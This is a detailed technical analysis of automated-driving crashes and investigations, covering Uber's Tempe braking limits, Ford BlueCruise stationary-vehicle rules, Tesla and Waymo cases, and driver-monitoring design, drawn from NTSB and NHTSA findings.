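Uber's own limits lengthen the stopping distance from 44.3 mph to about 135 feet, because at a jerk of 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². That was still far less than the 350 feet available. The car could have stopped within these limits if it had begun to brake about 2.1 seconds before impact. Until then, the situation was not an emergency by Uber's definition, so action suppression would not have applied. A correct prediction at any time in the first three and a half seconds would have been enough.

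At 1.2 seconds, the outcome depended on how quickly and how hard the car braked:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Distance needed to stop | Speed after 76 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 130 ft | 34 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 98 ft | 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 87 ft | 16 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | 68 ft | Stopped |

These figures are idealised because they ignore any brake delay and the fact that the car was already slowing for the turn. In the last row, the car stops with 8 feet to spare. At 43 mph it would cover that distance in about an eighth of a second, and real brakes may take longer than that to reach full force, so it is safer to read this row as a collision at a much lower speed.

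Most accounts give the jerk limit less attention than action suppression, but it made a large difference. If Uber had removed the one-second hold and allowed braking for mitigation but kept the jerk limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more. Removing only the hold, or only the ban on braking for mitigation, would also have done little. Without the hold, the system would have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier. With the hold still in place, permission to brake for mitigation would have taken effect only 0.2 seconds before impact.

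Estimates of this kind also depend on whether they count time or distance. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* quotes Humphreys, who calculated from the preliminary figures that 1.3 seconds of braking would have cut the speed from 43 to 24 mph. This estimate is too pessimistic, because a braking car would not yet have reached Herzberg after 1.3 seconds and would have kept slowing. The NTSB is similarly cautious. It treats braking as in time only if it starts at least about 2.1 seconds before impact, which is how long the car needs to stop at 0.92 g. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would at constant speed, so the true limit for full braking was a little over one second before impact.

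### The collision avoidance that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritise one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands.

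Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the car avoided her because slowing gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it struck her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo's system would therefore have begun to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome came from what each system was allowed to do in the last second or so. Stopping distance is also a strict standard for a crossing pedestrian, since a car that slows without stopping may arrive late enough to miss her.

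Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian braking function was also specified for speeds up to 43 mph, which was about what this crash required. Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same car model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities.

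### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software at several points in the chain:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes.
- It can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
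- Uber shortened action suppression in steps and then removed it.
- The car brakes in an emergency even if it can only reduce the force of the impact, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stay on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority.

The last change shows that the two technical obstacles could be solved within nine months. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence for the 45 mph roads where it had introduced suppression.

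Uber also ran the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at about 88 metres (290 feet), predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before that impact. This supports the view that the sensor data were good enough. It is weaker evidence about which repair mattered because, as the NTSB notes, the new version also contained other changes, and Uber ran the test itself on a crash it already knew in detail.

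### A test for other crashes

The same method works for any crash with a detailed enough log. Investigators find the last point in the chain where the information was still good enough to avoid the crash, and the failure is in the next step.

The investigator first uses the recorded speed and a stated deceleration to calculate the deadline for braking in time to avoid the crash. For Tempe, this was about 2.1 seconds before impact under Uber's braking limits, or a little over one second before impact at the brakes' full capacity. The investigator then examines each stage's output before the deadline and asks whether the crash would still have happened if every later stage had worked perfectly. If so, the information was already inadequate at that stage.

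At Tempe, the measured positions pass this test. They showed an object moving across the road towards the car's lane, and a perfect predictor could have used them regardless of the label. The predicted paths fail because they showed the object standing still or travelling along the next lane, which gave even a perfect planner no reason to brake. The decisive failure was therefore in prediction, where unstable labels triggered the software to discard or override the positions it had measured. Reed's scheme counts prediction as part of perception, so it classifies this as a perception error. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls the crash a "Perceive—Act breakdown", but that term covers the whole chain and doesn't identify what an engineer should repair.

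An investigator should repeat the test after the deadline, because information can become adequate again. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software still had the wrong label for Herzberg and had not correctly predicted that she would cross, but it had recognised an object in the car's path. Immediate hard braking would have greatly reduced the impact speed or perhaps let her get clear, but the planner's rules prohibited it. This was a separate decision error, and an investigator who stopped at the perception failure would not have identified those rules as something to fix.

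## Hazards a system is built to ignore or was not built for

At Tempe, Uber's rules suppressed braking after the software had recognised an emergency. Manufacturers also set rules for which objects their software should respond to, and choose the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. When a car runs into something in plain view, investigators have to distinguish three findings, because each calls for a different repair.

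| Finding | Evidence for it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system never detected the hazard | No object in the log while the hazard was in range and in view | Better sensors or better recognition |
| The software detected the hazard and discounted it by design | An object in the log, and a rule or threshold that ruled out a response | A different rule, or better evidence earlier |
| The vehicle was outside its operational design domain | Road, speed, weather or visibility beyond the developer's limits | Stop the system from running there, or extend what it can do |

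More than one of these can apply to the same crash, and a missing log can make it impossible to tell them apart. The two Ford crashes of 2024 show both problems.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. It was doing 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, in the centre of three lanes. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, which the car took about 12 seconds to cover. He had been glancing at the navigation screen and told police that he saw "a black thing". The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving. The Honda overturned and its driver died, while the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

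Another driver had come upon the stopped Honda first and changed lanes quickly to avoid it. The NTSB ruled out what testers call a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stopped one when the following car has little time left to react. The other driver saw the collision in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds after she changed lanes, so the Ford was not directly behind her. The investigators never learned why the Honda had stopped, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes intoxication.

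The Ford's sensors should also have had time to detect the Honda. The BlueCruise module can log a vehicle up to 492 feet ahead, and the Honda was within that distance for the last four and a half seconds before the crash. But without a record from this car's module, nobody can tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or the software discounted it.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help behind a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane. She or he was getting out of the car, and the Prius driver was standing beside it. The impact pushed the Elantra into the Prius, and both cars into a passing Toyota Corolla. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra died. The Ford's driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably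 using her phone, had minor injuries.

Shortly before, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. This Ford's module did record data. It logged the lead vehicle, meaning the one the system takes to be ahead in its own lane, using fused data from radar and camera:

| Time before impact | Lead vehicle in the log | Confidence (0 to 5) |
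|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Moving, 233 feet ahead, 15 to 17 feet to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | 0 |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 49 feet ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary, 26 feet ahead | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was about 209 feet away, so the system was tracking a moving car just beyond a stationary one in its own path.

An image stored by the forward camera one second before impact shows the Elantra roughly 100 feet ahead, with what appears to be a person beside it. The log records no lead vehicle at that moment, and the camera had reported no blockage. The Elantra was therefore visible to the camera, but the system failed to recognise it.

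The method used for Tempe leads to the same conclusion. At a deceleration of 1 g, the car had to start braking about 1.6 seconds before impact to stop in time, but the log first records a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. Full braking from that point would still have left an impact speed of about 61 mph.

Two gaps in the log weaken this result. The module stored data only on the lead vehicle, so the system may have detected the Elantra earlier, but more weakly, without selecting it. The module also kept only the last two seconds of data, so the NTSB could not establish when the Genesis moved aside or whether it had hidden the Elantra until it was too late.

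### Ford's rules for stationary vehicles

Two functions with different rules could have slowed the Fords. Adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed under BlueCruise, does not slow for a stationary vehicle when the Ford is travelling above 65 mph, as both Fords were. At lower speeds it can slow for one, but only if the sensors establish that the object is a hazard. Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never interpreted as moving, so the limit applies to a car that broke down before the Ford arrived but not to one the sensors tracked as it braked to a halt. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit.

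Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off. According to the manual, it responds to vehicles at any speed above 3 mph, and to pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 50 mph. The car brakes only when the fused radar and camera data reach confidence level 5, the highest. The data for the Elantra never rose above level 0. The function did not cover the person standing beside the Elantra, because the Ford was travelling more than 20 mph above the limit for detecting pedestrians. At the work zone's speed limit of 45 mph, it would have covered him.

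Ford requires the radar and camera to agree because each has a different weakness. Radar is good at measuring how fast an object approaches, but everything fixed to the ground approaches at the car's own speed, so a radar return from a stopped car can look much like one from a bridge or a sign. A camera can recognise the shape of a vehicle, but less reliably in the dark. Requiring agreement filters out many of the errors that either sensor would make alone, but it also means that a correct radar return is not enough when the camera fails at night. The NTSB thinks the most likely explanation for the Philadelphia crash is that radar alone picked up the Elantra at 0.4 seconds and the system did not treat that as sufficient.

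The 65 mph rule probably did not decide the outcome in Philadelphia, because the log shows no stationary vehicle until it was too late for the rule to matter. The rule may have been decisive in San Antonio, because if the sensors had detected the Honda several seconds before the crash, it would have prevented cruise control from slowing the car.

### Missed hazards and false braking

Ford told the NTSB that it chose the 65 mph limit because of false alarms. Software can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and Ford, like Uber, worried that unnecessary braking would be dangerous.

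The difficulty arises largely because real hazards are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and barriers for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and that the software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a stopped vehicle. The car would brake needlessly ten times for every real hazard. A threshold strict enough to cut the error rate to one in 100,000 would reduce this to one needless braking for every ten real hazards. But with a stricter threshold, the software also misses more real hazards, especially those the sensors detect poorly.

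Higher speeds make this worse, because the car has to start braking from further away, where its sensor data is less reliable. An error of one degree in an object's bearing puts it about 5 feet out of place at 300 feet, which is nearly half the width of a lane, so a car parked on the shoulder can appear to be in the road. Ford told the investigators that the software is more likely to select the wrong target at long range.

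A manufacturer can reduce this trade-off by requiring less confidence for milder responses. A needless chime does less harm than needless emergency braking, so Ford set a lower threshold for its collision warning than for braking. Even the lower threshold was too high to help in Philadelphia, where the car requested the warning only in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash.

Ford said that its balance is consistent with the rest of the industry, and that it would not expect current radar-camera systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The NTSB did not test that claim, but looked at what the main testing programmes required when Ford built the cars. For a stopped vehicle ahead, NHTSA's ratings tested braking at up to 25 mph and warnings at up to 45 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers,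 tested braking at up to 25 mph, and the European ratings programme Euro NCAP went up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all of these programmes, but none of them tested at speeds close to those of the two crashes.

More recent tests are harder. The current Euro NCAP protocol includes a test in which a car under cruise control approaches a stationary vehicle at up to about 81 mph. Manufacturers can therefore be asked to demonstrate that their cars respond to stopped vehicles at highway speed, though this doesn't prove that a 2022 car could have passed.

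The false-alarm argument also better supports the braking rules than the speeds at which Ford lets BlueCruise operate. Above 65 mph, Ford relies on the driver to notice a broken-down car, yet it allows hands-free driving up to 80 mph. The mode that requires hands on the wheel works up to 113 mph.

Both crashes happened on what Ford calls Blue Zones, the mapped, limited-access highways where it permits hands-free driving. The Philadelphia work zone still qualified because its lanes were wide enough and its markings clear. Both cars were therefore inside the operational design domain Ford had set, but the NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was probably beyond the capabilities of their collision warning and emergency braking. An investigator should record both facts, because together they show that the problem was how broadly Ford had defined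 the domain. The Board asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would, among other things, set maximum speeds for partial automation based on what the whole system can do.

### Stopping from 72 mph and from 45 mph

The Philadelphia car was travelling at about 72 mph where the limit was 45. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so at 1.6 times the limit the car needed 2.56 times the braking distance. The figures below are based on a driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds and steady braking at 1 g, which the NTSB considers typically achievable for a car like this on a dry, level road. They exclude the fraction of a second that brakes take to reach full force.

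| | From 45 mph | From 72 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance at 1 g | 68 ft | 173 ft |
| Distance covered in a 1.5-second reaction | 99 ft | 158 ft |
| Total for a human driver | 167 ft | 332 ft |
| Speed left after 68 feet of braking | Stopped | 56 mph |

The curve and crest of the road left a sight line of at least 524 feet. With an unobstructed view, an attentive driver could have stopped from either 45 or 72 mph, but the margin at 72 mph was much smaller if the Genesis blocked the view for part of that distance. Speed matters even more when a system detects a hazard late. If the car had begun full braking when the Elantra first appeared in the log, 49 feet ahead, it would have hit the Elantra at about 61 mph from an initial speed of 72 mph, but at about 24 mph from 45 mph.

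### Earlier Tesla crashes

The NTSB had found the same gap in crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. In Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit a semitrailer that was crossing the road, killing the car's driver. The Board found that Tesla had not designed the car's systems to identify a lorry crossing its path. In March 2019 a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit another crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver again died. A lorry crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the car's direction of travel, so a forward radar measures about the same closing speed for it as for a bridge.

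In January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes (a "cut-out"), leaving a parked fire engine ahead. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph, injuring no one. Its emergency braking did not activate. A cut-off like Ford's would not have applied at that speed, so removing such cut-offs is unlikely to fix every failure to respond to a stationary vehicle.

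After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to build in safeguards that would prevent drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. Ford was not one of them, because it did not yet sell such a system. It later restricted hands-free BlueCruise to limited-access highways it calls Blue Zones, which the Board considers a beneficial design. These highways have no crossing traffic, so the restriction largely removes the hazard that killed the drivers in Williston and Delray Beach, but it does not address the hazard of a car that has broken down in a traffic lane.

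### The new federal braking standard

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which makes automatic emergency braking compulsory on new light vehicles. As the NTSB described the rule in March 2026, most vehicles must comply by 1 September 2029. It sets these requirements:

- At speeds up to 62 mph, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one.
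- From 62 to 90.1 mph, emergency braking must activate, but the rule does not specify how much speed it must shed.
- The car must avoid hitting pedestrians at speeds up to 45.4 mph.
- The requirements also apply at night with dipped headlights.

Both Fords were travelling at speeds where the standard requires only that braking activate, not that it prevent a collision. The NTSB calculated that a car that just manages to stop from 62 mph must start braking about 146 feet from a stationary vehicle. If it braked equally hard from the same distance at 74 mph, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. The Board cites crash research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. It still calls the benefit speculative, because a car could meet the standard by braking much later. Had the Philadelphia car been travelling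 at 45 mph, the standard would have required it to avoid the Elantra completely.

In the standard's tests for vehicles ahead, the other vehicle is stopped, moving slowly or braking. None of these tests includes a lorry crossing the road, so a car could pass them all and still hit one, as the Teslas did in Williston and Delray Beach.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Other recent cases concern whether a system can detect that conditions have become too difficult for it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and the driver must stay ready to intervene. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when camera visibility becomes poor and warn the driver.

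NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, the agency suspects that the detection system fails to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. It reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, glare or airborne matter such as dust had impaired the cameras, and the system gave no alert until immediately before the crash, if at all. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

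In these crashes, therefore, the cameras missed a vehicle and the software did not detect that their view was degraded. NHTSA is investigating the second failure. A camera that glare can blind may be acceptable in a car with an attentive driver, provided the driver learns of the problem in time to act.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA closed the preliminary stage, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla had also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so nine is better treated as a minimum.

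As the inquiry continued, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), in which the Chinese outlet 快科技 relays reporting by the website Electrek. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". The document could show what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras, but its title alone does not establish this. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

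The latest stage on record is the engineering analysis, which Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes as a current probe. NHTSA has not determined that a defect exists, and the inquiry has not led to a recall.

The same article reports a crash on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. Until they have the car's logs, they cannot tell whether the automation was on and failed to respond to a stationary vehicle, as in other crashes, or was off.

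### Waymo's flooded roads and closed freeways

A Waymo taxi has no driver to warn, so its Level 4 system must itself recognise and avoid conditions it cannot handle. Waymo recalled its software twice in 2026 because it might fail to do so. The filings are NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), for recall 26E026, and *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), for recall 26E035.

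| | Recall 26E026 | Recall 26E035 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's report to NHTSA | 1 May 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Fault named | On higher-speed roads, the vehicle may slow and then drive into standing water | The vehicle may enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed |
| Systems affected | 3,791, fifth and sixth generation | 3,871, fifth generation |
| Interim measure | Tighter weather limits and updated maps | Restricted freeway driving |
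| Final remedy | Still in development on 11 May | Still in development on 17 June |

Neither filing describes a completed final remedy. Both interim measures narrow the operational design domain and leave the underlying fault to a later update. Such restrictions can be applied quickly, and every affected vehicle had the flood measures by 20 April, before Waymo filed its report. They reduce exposure to the hazard but do not improve the software's ability to recognise it, so the success of the flood measures depends on how well Waymo can predict where and when roads will flood.

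The fault descriptions suggest different errors. A vehicle that slows before entering water may have detected something ahead and then wrongly decided it was passable, but NHTSA does not say why the vehicles slowed. Waymo plans software that will detect when the vehicle is in a construction zone and avoid entering one, which suggests that the existing software did not reliably recognise closures. NHTSA does not say whether the existing software missed the cones and signs or detected them but failed to conclude that the road was shut.

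## Failures of human monitoring

In a car with partial automation, and in most test vehicles, a person is supposed to notice what the system misses and step in, whereas a driverless taxi has to detect its own limits. If that person does nothing, investigators need to find out why, because "human error" is too vague to show what should be fixed. Blocking phone use would not prevent a crash caused by drunkenness, and no driver can respond to a hazard that appears half a second before impact.

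| Explanation | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Attention went to something other than the road | Gaze log, cabin image, phone records, the driver's account |
| Impairment | Alcohol, drugs, fatigue or illness reduced the ability to respond | Blood tests, officers' observations, sleep history |
| Overreliance | The driver trusted the automation too far and stopped monitoring it properly | Repeated alerts, a long pattern of looking away, no reaction to an obvious hazard |
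| Deliberate misuse | The driver knowingly broke the system's conditions of use or evaded its safeguards | A game running on a phone, a weight on the steering wheel |
| Impossible takeover | Even an attentive person had too little time | Sight line, speed, timing of any alert, reactions of other drivers |

Several of these classifications can apply to the same accident. For example, a driver may become distracted because they rely too much on the automation. It makes sense to check first whether anyone could have taken over in time, because if not, the driver's inattention did not decide the outcome.

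### Whether an attentive driver had time

The answer differs between the two Ford crashes in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio the driver had a clear line of sight to the stopped Honda for about 12 seconds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 1 g, he needed about 350 feet to stop, or 3.2 seconds of travel at the car's speed. At night it takes longer to recognise that a vehicle is stationary, because the main cue is how quickly its image grows. Traffic was also sparse, so he had little reason to expect a stopped car. Even so, he had several seconds to spare, and the driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time.

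At 71 mph, the Philadelphia driver's sight line was about 5 seconds long, and she needed about 3.1 seconds to stop. But the Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden the stopped Elantra for part of that time, and no record shows when the Genesis moved aside. If it moved less than about 3 seconds before impact, an attentive driver at that speed could have braked or swerved but probably could not have stopped in time.

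The NTSB nevertheless concluded that she had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and start an evasive manoeuvre. It based this partly on the 45 mph speed limit, at which the hazard would have been in view for nearly 8 seconds. That is a fair way to judge her driving, since she was responsible for the speed, but it does not show that an attentive driver at 72 mph would have avoided the crash.

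### Where the San Antonio driver was looking

The driver monitoring system, which consists of sensors and software that judge whether the driver is attending, logged the San Antonio driver's gaze five times a second. The log for the last five seconds contains six glances:

| Seconds before impact | Direction of gaze | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Infotainment screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
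| 3.2 to 1.6 | Infotainment screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Infotainment screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for 1 second in total. One passage of the NTSB's report gives a total of at most 0.4 seconds, but that appears to be the longest single glance, because the six durations add up to 5 seconds only if the total is 1 second.

Brief glances like these can be enough to spot a hazard, but mainly when the viewer expects one. In laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, participants detected sudden hazards from less than half a second of road footage when half the scenes contained one. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe reduced the share to 1% of scenes, participants missed 57% of the hazards. A stopped car on a quiet motorway is rare, so it is closer to the 1% condition.

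Drivers also respond more slowly to hazards after longer glances away from the road. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard developed just after drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to respond. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and collided more often. The participants were driving manually, so these figures may understate the delay for someone who has stopped supervising an automated car.

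The car's telematics recorded two warnings to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each issued after the driver had looked away continuously for 5 or 8 seconds. The second of these glances therefore began at least 13 seconds before the crash, about when the Honda came into view. He also looked away for 4 of the last 5 seconds, so he was looking elsewhere for at least 8 of the 12 seconds in which he could have seen the Honda.

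The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30. That seems higher than the data establish, because most of the glance that triggered the first alert came before the 30-second period began. Counting only the time he looked away within that period gives a minimum of 10 to 13 seconds, depending on how long he had looked away before each alert. He may have looked away at other times that the data do not show.

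This is strong evidence of distraction, and the driver's account supports it. He told police that he was following directions to a charging station. He told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen, but also that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He declined, through his attorney, to speak to the NTSB.

The evidence against impairment is weaker. A police officer at the scene tested the driver's eye movements and saw no signs of intoxication, but Texas does not automatically require a toxicology test after a fatal crash, and the NTSB does not cite one for him. The cabin photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows his head at or near the headrest, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. The gaze log shows that he was glancing at the screen at that moment, and looking down also lowers the eyelids, so his eyes do not necessarily indicate drowsiness.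 The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

The finding of overreliance is more of an inference. The NTSB based it on the glance pattern, the earlier alerts and evidence that the driver understood BlueCruise and its limits. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. The conclusion is reasonable because a driver steering by hand could hardly have looked away for so long without drifting out of the lane. But people also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars, and there is no record of how this driver behaved without automation.

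### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, the log recorded the driver's gaze as on the windshield throughout the last five seconds, but the cabin photograph showed what looked like a phone in her left hand. Her eyes were open, and her hands were near the 11 and 1 o'clock positions on the steering wheel.

To find out whether the software could mistake a phone for the road, NTSB investigators put a test driver in the same model of car and matched the position of the seat, steering wheel, body and arms. They asked him to look at a phone and at markers on and below the windshield, and noted how the software classified his gaze:

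| Where he looked | No phone | Phone held upright | Phone held sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the phone, or without one at the top of the wheel | Instruments | Front windshield | Front windshield |
| At the lower windshield | Front windshield | Front windshield | Front windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left | Instruments | Instruments | Alternated between the two |

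The software was mostly accurate about the direction of the driver's gaze, but it could not identify what he was looking at. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. A phone held there is in nearly the same direction as the road. The camera's maximum tracking error was 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the windshield's lower edge, so the investigators placed the markers at least that far from the boundary.

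The test used one driver and one car, which is enough to show that the weakness exists but not that the Philadelphia driver was reading a phone. Her phone records rule out a call or text message at the time of the crash, though not the use of another app. The NTSB calls phone use "likely" and says that the system would have permitted it.

A hospital blood test gave direct evidence of impairment. It measured 0.126 g/dL of alcohol in her serum about three and a half hours after the crash. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided by 1.2 to get 0.105 g/dL. It then added the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL an hour. The resulting estimate for the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08. The calculation assumes that she had already absorbed all the alcohol she drank.

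A separate blood test found 7 ng/mL of THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. This result is harder to interpret, because nobody documented when the sample was taken and frequent users can have such levels long after the effects have worn off. Ford's monitoring system could not have detected the effects of either substance, because Ford designed it to detect only distraction. Another Ford feature infers drowsiness from variations in steering, so it works only while the driver is steering.

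The NTSB also found misuse. BlueCruise had warned the driver to look at the road 26 seconds before impact, and she then apparently held her phone where the camera could not distinguish looking at it from looking at the road. She may have done this to avoid alerts, or because the top of the steering wheel is a convenient place to rest a phone. Investigators did not interview her and could not establish how well she knew the system, so her intention remains uncertain. They had clearer evidence of intentional misuse in the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, where a driver was playing a game on his phone while using Tesla's Autopilot.

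### How Ford's five-second rule works

The San Antonio driver spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at a screen, but the software classified him as attentive and issued no alert in that time. It used Ford's definition of distraction, which is looking away from the road continuously for more than five seconds.

When the timer reaches 5 seconds, the car shows a visual warning and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes 3 seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. But a 0.2-second look at the road normally resets the timer. A driver who has been looking far from the road, such as at the floor, must look at the road for longer, though Ford calls this case atypical.

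Suppose a driver looks at a screen for 4.5 seconds, looks at the road for 0.5 seconds, and repeats this for a minute. The driver looks away from the road for 54 seconds in total, but the timer never reaches 5 seconds, so no alert sounds. At 75 mph, the car travels about 495 feet during each glance at the screen, and more than a mile over all of them.

Euro NCAP sets stricter requirements for its top ratings:

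| | Ford system in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP protocol, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Normally 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the wheel | Not detected | Detection required |

Under this protocol, the driver in the example would get an alert 3 seconds into the first glance. A driver who looked away for 2.5 seconds at a time, and looked back at the road for half a second between glances, would stay below the 3-second limit. But the total time spent looking away would reach 10 seconds after 11.5 seconds of driving, because half a second of looking at the road is too short to reset the count.

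In San Antonio, a 3-second limit would have brought the last alert forward by at least 2 seconds, to about 10 seconds before impact, when the Honda was roughly 1,100 feet away. The three later glances at the screen would not have breached that limit, as each was shorter than 2 seconds, the maximum NHTSA's guidelines recommend for a single glance at an in-vehicle device. Only a rule that adds glances together could have flagged them, and the Ford did not record enough to show whether the total would have reached 10 seconds in time.

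The Philadelphia driver's hands were in the part of the wheel where Euro NCAP's protocol requires systems to detect a phone. The protocol is a rating standard that is newer than both cars, so they did not breach it, but it shows that a stricter design is now feasible. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB reported in March 2026.

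### Steering-wheel torque as a measure of attention

Ford's camera improved on the method in earlier Level 2 cars, which sensed torque, or turning force, from the driver's hands on the steering wheel. On the trip that ended in the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the Tesla driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes, and the car detected torque on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time.

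That figure shows how little steering input Autopilot required, but it does not measure how long the driver watched the road, because a driver can watch the road without turning the wheel or hold the wheel while reading a phone. The NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop a better way to sense engagement. By 2026 it had rated five of the responses acceptable and one unacceptable. Ford's hands-on mode still uses steering torque but combines it with the camera. It gives a first warning after 15 seconds without torque.

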